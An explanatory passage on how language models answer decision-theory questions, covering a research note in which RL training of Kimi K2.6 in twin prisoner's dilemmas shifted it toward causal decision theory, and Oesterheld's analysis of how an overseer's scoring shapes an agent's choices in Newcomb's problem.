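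Of the other 17 departures, 13 were on questions where Cooper thinks EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory all agree, so a preference for one of the newer theories can't explain them. One was a disguised smoking lesion, where Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. In the informal test, which named the problem, its predecessor Opus 4.5 had said it would smoke. The two models differ, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about inferring a general disposition from an answer to a famous puzzle.

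### Training a model against its copy

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, looks at choices, answers and endorsements together. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of a twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player is another instance of the same model. In one version, two market vendors each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 and the other loses 1.

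For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 responses and graded each one by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. Training then reinforced responses with grades above the group's average and discouraged the rest. If 12 responses hold and 4 slash, each hold earns 7/15, or about 0.47, and each slash earns 24/15, or 1.6. The average is 0.75, so training makes slashing more common. The same happens with any mixture, even though a group averages 1 if everyone holds and 0 if everyone slashes.

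EDT's recommendation here depends on what Kimi knows about itself. Two instances hold the price with the same probability p, but each makes its own random draw. If Kimi were certain that p is 0.9, that knowledge would screen off its choice as evidence about its copy, as in the tickle defence. Holding would be worth 0.8 and slashing 1.8, so even EDT would recommend slashing. If Kimi instead thought p equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, holding would raise its probability that the copy holds to 0.82, and slashing would lower it to 0.18. Holding would then be worth 0.64 and slashing 0.36. The grading compares responses that all come from one policy, so in effect it treats p as known.

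Training also changed Kimi's answers outside these games. When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. But it never said yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

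When Kimi's answers favoured a theory other than CDT, it had mostly been functional or updateless decision theory, and Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each endorsed functional decision theory in all 100 samples. A model whose answers agree with EDT on a benchmark therefore need not endorse EDT. The experimenters designed the training to produce the effect cheaply. They think developers are very unlikely to train on twin dilemmas directly, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied multi-agent training.

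### What the overseer looks at

How a designer assigns rewards can matter as much as how the agent reasons. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by the expected value of its results. The agent uses a decision theory to pursue the score, and the overseer also uses one to calculate it.

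Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and that the overseer sees only which boxes it takes. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The act causes the score, so a causal agent and an evidential agent will both choose whichever act the overseer's theory scores higher.

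If the overseer instead counts the money afterwards, she learns nothing more from the act, and both kinds of overseer give the same score. The agent's choice then depends on its own decision theory. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both, as they would if they wanted the money itself.

When a causal overseer sees only that the agent took both boxes, she too believes that it probably got only $1,000. If her scores reflect that belief, she will train the agent to take one box. To train it to take both boxes, which she considers rational, she has to give scores that she believes are wrong.

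Oesterheld's argument covers single decisions by an agent that already follows a particular decision theory and has a model of the world. He left open which theory actual learning methods follow. Bell and colleagues later answered this for programs that learn the value of each action. Kimi's training resembles the case where the overseer counts the money, because each grade depended on what the other responses actually chose. If the grader had looked only at Kimi's own choice and assumed that the copy would match it, it would have given 1 for holding the price and 0 for slashing it, and the same training procedure would have reinforced cooperation.

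A designer who wants the overseer's theory to prevail must therefore have her assign the score before she sees any results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning.
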